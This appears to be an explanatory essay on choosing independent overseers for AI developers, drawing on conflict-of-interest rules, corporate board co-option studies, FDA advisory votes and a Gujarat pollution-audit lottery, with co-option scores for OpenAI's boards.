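Divestment can be expensive. Anyone who sold shares in a leading AI developer in 2023 missed most of the industry's growth since then. The United States reduces one part of the cost by letting officials who must sell an asset postpone the capital gains tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Shares in private companies and venture funds are harder to sell quickly, and a forced sale may bring a low price.

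Some officials use a blind trust, in which an independent manager controls their investments without telling them what it buys or sells. The trust works poorly at first because the official knows which investments went into it. Even selling every investment does not end an official's friendships in the industry or any hope of returning to it.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period gives old loyalties time to weaken and makes it harder to profit from a public post. Under US law, a former official may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific case, such as a contract, that the official worked on personally and substantially. For a year after leaving, senior officials also may not lobby their old department. But these rules do not generally stop them from taking the job or advising their new employer behind the scenes.

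Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister had appointed Hogarth, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, 15 months after he left office. The British committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office. The committee could not punish him if he ignored this advice, and the government closed it the same month.

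Financial News reported on September 10, 2026 that Matt Clifford, who had advised two British prime ministers on AI, had stepped down as chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on September 7 and joined Anthropic. A gap of even six months between the two jobs would have made it harder to suspect that he had shaped his work in his last months in public office to suit his next employer.

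A required gap between jobs may mean that the overseer arrives too late. A one-year gap between Christiano's government work and his seat at OpenAI would have kept him off the safety committee until at least September 2027. He thinks AI could become catastrophically dangerous before then. Experts may also refuse a public job if they can't work in their field for a year afterwards. An appointing body that wants a long gap could pay them during it, as some banks pay departing traders to stay at home.

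It makes sense to require overseers to wait longer before joining a developer than after leaving one. The appointing body can manage past ties through divestment and recusal, but neither helps much against an overseer's unspoken hope of a future job with a developer.

### Exclusion

An exclusion rule bars people with a particular tie from serving. The EU's scientific panel excludes anyone who currently has a job or contract with an AI provider. Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano in effect excluded themselves when they left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over possible conflicts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of nuclear companies whose shares many of its staff may not own. An AI regulator could keep a similar list of developers and their main suppliers.

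A clear ban is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge how much a tie affects a particular person. But it also bars people whom the tie would not have influenced. Bans on current jobs and direct shareholdings exclude far fewer suitable people than bans on past jobs, because a candidate who wants the seat can usually quit the job or sell the shares.

Developers could also exploit a broad ban by offering small contracts to the best independent evaluators, who would then have to choose between that income and a seat on the EU panel. Rich spouses in divorce cases use a similar tactic when they consult every good law firm in town so that none of them can represent the other side. There is no evidence that any AI company has offered contracts for this purpose. The Commission could make the tactic less effective by paying panel members enough to replace the contracts they give up.

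## Evidence on how selection affects oversight

Nobody has run a controlled study of how AI overseers behave depending on who chose them. Such a study would need many similar bodies that choose members differently, and a record of how those members voted. AI has only a handful of oversight bodies, most less than three years old, and they discuss nearly everything in private. Researchers writing about AI overseers in 2025 and 2026 therefore counted members, compared written rules or judged single cases. Corporate Europe Observatory, for example, counted the corporate members of Europe's AI standards committee but did not test whether they had weakened any standard.

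The best evidence comes from company boards, drug regulation and pollution audits. Studies of boards and drug committees mostly compare people who already hold their seats, so part of any difference may come from the kind of company or expert involved rather than from how they were chosen. The pollution study is stronger because the researchers chose by lottery which factories would get a new audit system.

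### Independent boards and company performance

Stock exchange rules and OpenAI's promise to California both rely on a majority of independent directors. Economists have struggled to show that such a majority improves a company's results. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) found that large American companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest. Companies with low profits tended to add independent directors, but the paper found no evidence that this helped them.

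Later results depend on the period studied. *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2013) found that companies with more independent boards had worse operating results before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American corporate governance in 2002, and better ones afterwards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes clean evidence on requiring independent boards as "limited and contested". Some companies met the requirement without replacing any directors, because the new definition of independence let them reclassify existing ones.

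OpenAI could do the same, since its board decides which directors are independent. The research on profits gives little reason to expect that an independent majority alone will make OpenAI more careful. But it can't rule this out, because a board might add nothing to profits in ordinary years and still stop a disastrous release.

### Chief executives who help to pick directors

Evidence on how boards treat their chief executives is more relevant to AI oversight than evidence on company profits. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, found that companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or no such committee existed. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share prices reacted less favourably than other companies'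 did. Investors apparently doubted that a director the chief executive had helped to choose would provide much oversight.

Shivdasani and Yermack's data cover 1994 to 1996, before the exchanges required independent nominating committees. In 1998, about 54% of large American companies still had a chief executive on the nominating committee or had no such committee. By 2010, the figure was 1.9%.

Anthropic, by contrast, has put its president on the nominating committee. The 1999 study suggests that this could bring in directors with closer ties to management, but the committee has little say over the directors the trust elects. The companies in the study probably had no similar trust.

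Share prices are also a poor guide to safety. Investors in an AI developer might welcome a director who would never delay a release, so the share price could rise when the company appoints a weak overseer.

### Directors who joined after the chief executive

A chief executive can influence appointments without sitting on any committee. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this influence by counting the directors who joined after the chief executive took office:

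Co-option = co-opted directors ÷ all directors on the board

A score of 0 means every director joined before the chief executive, and a score of 1 means every director joined after. Directors who joined earlier probably hired the chief executive, while those who joined later may feel they partly owe their seats to that person.

The three economists examined about 1,500 listed American companies of all sizes from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual tests, but 47% of all directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office.

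Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company's shares do badly. When co-option was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average, this link was almost two-thirds weaker, and on a fully co-opted board it nearly vanished. The same increase in co-option was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or $345,000 a year, but pay did not follow performance any more closely. It was also associated with about 3% more capital spending, but this result disappeared when the researchers compared companies within the same industry.

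Coles and colleagues' most useful finding for choosing overseers is that independent directors who joined a board after the chief executive were no better at monitoring than directors who also joined later but failed the independence tests. Boards with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive paid the chief executive less and were readier to dismiss one after bad results.

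Causation could run in the other direction, since a successful chief executive stays longer, earns more and sees more directors join. The researchers controlled for the chief executive's years in office and for lasting differences between companies. They also used the rules the exchanges proposed in 2002, which forced some companies to find new independent directors. Because these directors all joined under a sitting chief executive, the rules raised co-option even though they were meant to strengthen boards.

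This test confirmed the effect on pay. It supported the effect on dismissals with less certainty, and the effect on investment was too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers also used a crude measure of dismissal, treating any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, which would include someone who left for a better job.

Co-option may also have benefits. Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs that it raises the market value of companies that depend heavily on research and specialised knowledge, as AI developers do. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, perhaps because managers can take risks without fearing for their jobs. The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes both this view and the argument that co-opted directors fail to protect shareholders.

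At an AI company, a loyal board could protect a chief executive who takes reckless risks, or one who delays a profitable model despite investors' demands to release it. Co-option measures how likely directors are to side with the chief executive, so its effect on safety depends on what the chief executive wants.

### OpenAI's co-option score

The table below gives OpenAI's co-option score from two starting points, Sam Altman's appointment as chief executive in 2019 and his return in November 2023. The score is based on when each person first joined an OpenAI board. Altman does not count as co-opted, because he was a director before he became chief executive. Bret Taylor joined in the settlement that brought Altman back, so he counts as co-opted when the score starts in 2019 but not when it starts in 2023.

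| Body | Members | Joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019 | Joined after his return in November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board that dismissed Altman in 2023 | 6 | 1 (17%) | Not applicable |
| OpenAI Foundation's board, December 2026 | 11 | 9 (82%) | 8 (73%) |
| Company's board, December 2026 | 9 | 7 (78%) | 6 (67%) |
| Safety and Security Committee, December 2026 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) |

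All the 2026 scores are well above the study's 47% average. Before the 2026 appointments, OpenAI described seven of the Foundation's eight directors as independent. Only one of the seven, Adam D'Angelo, had joined the board before Altman became chief executive. In the study, independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office held about a third of the seats.

The board that dismissed Altman had the lowest score in the table, which fits the theory, but it is only one case. Helen Toner, the one co-opted member, was among the four directors who voted against him. OpenAI was also growing quickly, so the directors were not responding to poor results.

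The measure works poorly for founder-led companies because their chief executives did not inherit a board chosen by others. Altman co-chaired OpenAI's board from 2015 and was still on it when D'Angelo joined in 2018. If the count starts in 2015, every director except Altman is co-opted. The same is true at Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg has run since he founded it.

Founders like Zuckerberg also had little effect on the study's results, because Coles and colleagues relied mainly on changes within each company over time, and a founder's score hardly changes once it is close to 100%. Their main analysis of dismissals excluded companies that dismissed no chief executive during the period.

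A director's joining date also doesn't show who chose them. When the board appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman in March 2024, Altman had no vote because he regained his seat the same day. Paul Christiano was appointed after two attorneys general demanded another director who did not sit on the company's board. The score counts all three as co-opted, just as it would a friend Altman had picked himself.

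At Anthropic, four of the six directors in October 2026 (67%) had joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive. The trust had elected three of those four. Such a high share could result from managers having gained control of the board or from the trust doing its job.

The score is still a useful warning sign. A company with a high score could respond by publishing who proposed each director, who voted and whether the chief executive took part.

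### Directors with social ties

An overseer can be close to a chief executive who did not choose them. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) added social ties, such as a shared university, to the usual tests of financial and family ties. By the usual tests, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties were also counted.

Companies whose boards passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less than those whose boards passed only the usual one, and based pay and job security more on performance. As with co-option, the comparison can't show that friendship was the cause, since companies that choose directors from the chief executive's circle may have other weaknesses.

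The finding is most relevant to Anthropic's trust, where Christiano and Neil "Buddy" Shah had personal or professional links to the founders before they became trustees. It suggests that trustees who are friends of the founders might be slow to replace a director the founders like. The comparison is imperfect because trustees do not set the chief executive's pay or directly dismiss him. Friendships in AI safety also cross company lines, so Christiano's old ties to Anthropic's founders could make him harder on OpenAI, whose safety committee he now sits on, or lead people to think he is.

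Social ties can also help. *External Networking*, a study of links between directors and chief executives, suggests that a chief executive may know more about the quality of candidates who are friends, and may be more willing to share private information with a friendly board. Such sharing could matter a great deal at an AI developer, but less to a safety committee with its own staff and direct access to test results.

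### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. The data also included the financial interests that members had reported.

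The table compares the odds that members with financial ties voted for the sponsor with the odds for members without ties. The last column shows the chance of a vote for the sponsor that these odds imply, assuming a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting that way.

| Member's ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial interest in the sponsor only | 1.49 times higher | 60% |
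| Financial interests in the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times higher, which could be chance | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times higher | 83% |

Members with ties to only one company therefore clearly tended to favour it, while those with ties to several showed no clear tendency. The effect was much stronger among members who had advised only the sponsor. But the money may not have caused it, because companies tend to recruit advisers who already think well of their drugs. Members with ties to several companies may also have been biased, since their figure is still slightly above that for members with no ties.

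A biased member does not necessarily change the committee's decision. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, described research that found conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. Both findings can be right, because a few biased votes rarely overturn a large majority.

The closest match to these one-company ties is on the UN's scientific panel on AI, where four members work for technology companies. A job is probably a stronger tie than most of those the drug experts reported. The EU's panel bars current ties of this kind but does not bar people who recently sat on a developer's advisory council. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the European Commission should ask specifically about such seats and find out whether the person also advised other developers.

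The results also give some support to Taylor, who defended his place at OpenAI partly by saying that his company buys from several AI suppliers. But buying from a company differs from receiving money from it, and a customer can depend heavily on one supplier.

The comparison with drugs could fail because AI developers compete differently. A drug company usually loses when a competitor's similar drug wins approval, so an expert with ties to both has reasons to lean either way. AI developers also compete, but many would benefit from weaker rules. An expert with money from three developers might judge any one model fairly and still oppose a costly requirement for all of them. Ties to several developers would then be less worrying when the EU panel votes on a warning about one model than when it advises on rules for every model.

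Members without an obvious commercial role can also have industry ties. The FDA's committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the agency has paid less attention to these representatives' conflicts of interest than to the scientists', although drug companies fund some of the organisations the representatives work with. The EU's Advisory Forum on AI also reserves a place for civil society, and its organisers should ask who funds the groups there. This funding may be harder to trace in AI, where some of the money comes from foundations whose founders invested in developers.

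### Auditors whom a lottery assigned

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have independent audits. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system had protections that Illinois's AI law lacks. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

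Audit reports under the old system were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of collecting and analysing the samples properly. Some auditors had probably not taken the readings they reported.

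Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 factories near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A lottery put about half of them into the new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
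- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution the most.

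Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about factories in the new one. The experiment therefore improved auditors' behaviour without replacing them. For AI audits, this suggests that carefully vetting auditors' skills and character won't be enough if developers still choose and pay them. The finding applies to the annual audits in Illinois and to the external evaluators under the EU's code of practice. It also applies to the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, if that body only decides which auditors developers may hire.

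The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. A state that copied only the central fund might not get the same results.

The reform could also be less effective for AI audits than for pollution audits. Two honest teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but they may disagree about whether a model hides its goals. A bonus for matching a second team's results could then discourage auditors from reporting unusual findings. It would be safer to use repeat tests only for the parts of an audit with clear answers, such as whether the developer ran the tests it reported.

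Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In both years, those who volunteered for the experiment could have audited more factories than it included. In AI, a regulator would first have to remove auditors with a conflict of interest from the draw, which might leave only one or two.

The penalties also differ. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, so an accurate report gave the owner a reason to clean up. The first fine under Illinois's law is small for the developers it covers. Publishing the reports might help in Illinois, but the experiment offers no evidence that publicity alone would have reduced pollution.

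False reports may also be less common in AI than in Gujarat, where a factory could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, because a specialist who examines a leading AI model has a more valuable reputation to lose. Pressure on that specialist is more likely to affect which tests they run and how they word doubtful results, and those biases are harder to catch than an invented number.

### How AI bodies could produce their own evidence

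The evidence from Gujarat is good because the regulator there agreed to a fair test. The European Commission could run a smaller one with its scientific panel. For some tasks, it could draw experts by lot from the qualified members without conflicts of interest. Outside reviewers could later compare their opinions with those of experts the Commission chose, without knowing which were which. If the Commission also published how members vote on warnings about models, researchers could match the votes with members' declarations of interests, as Pham-Kanter did for votes on drugs.

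OpenAI could publish the date, result and vote split of each request its safety committee makes for a delay, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then see whether directors who joined after Altman's return vote differently from D'Angelo, although five people are too few for a statistical test.

Illinois can't yet assign auditors, but lawmakers could pay a second team to repeat part of each audit starting in 2028. Because there are so few developers, a lottery would take many years to produce a reliable average. The first useful evidence would probably be a single case in which the second team found something the developer's own auditor had missed.
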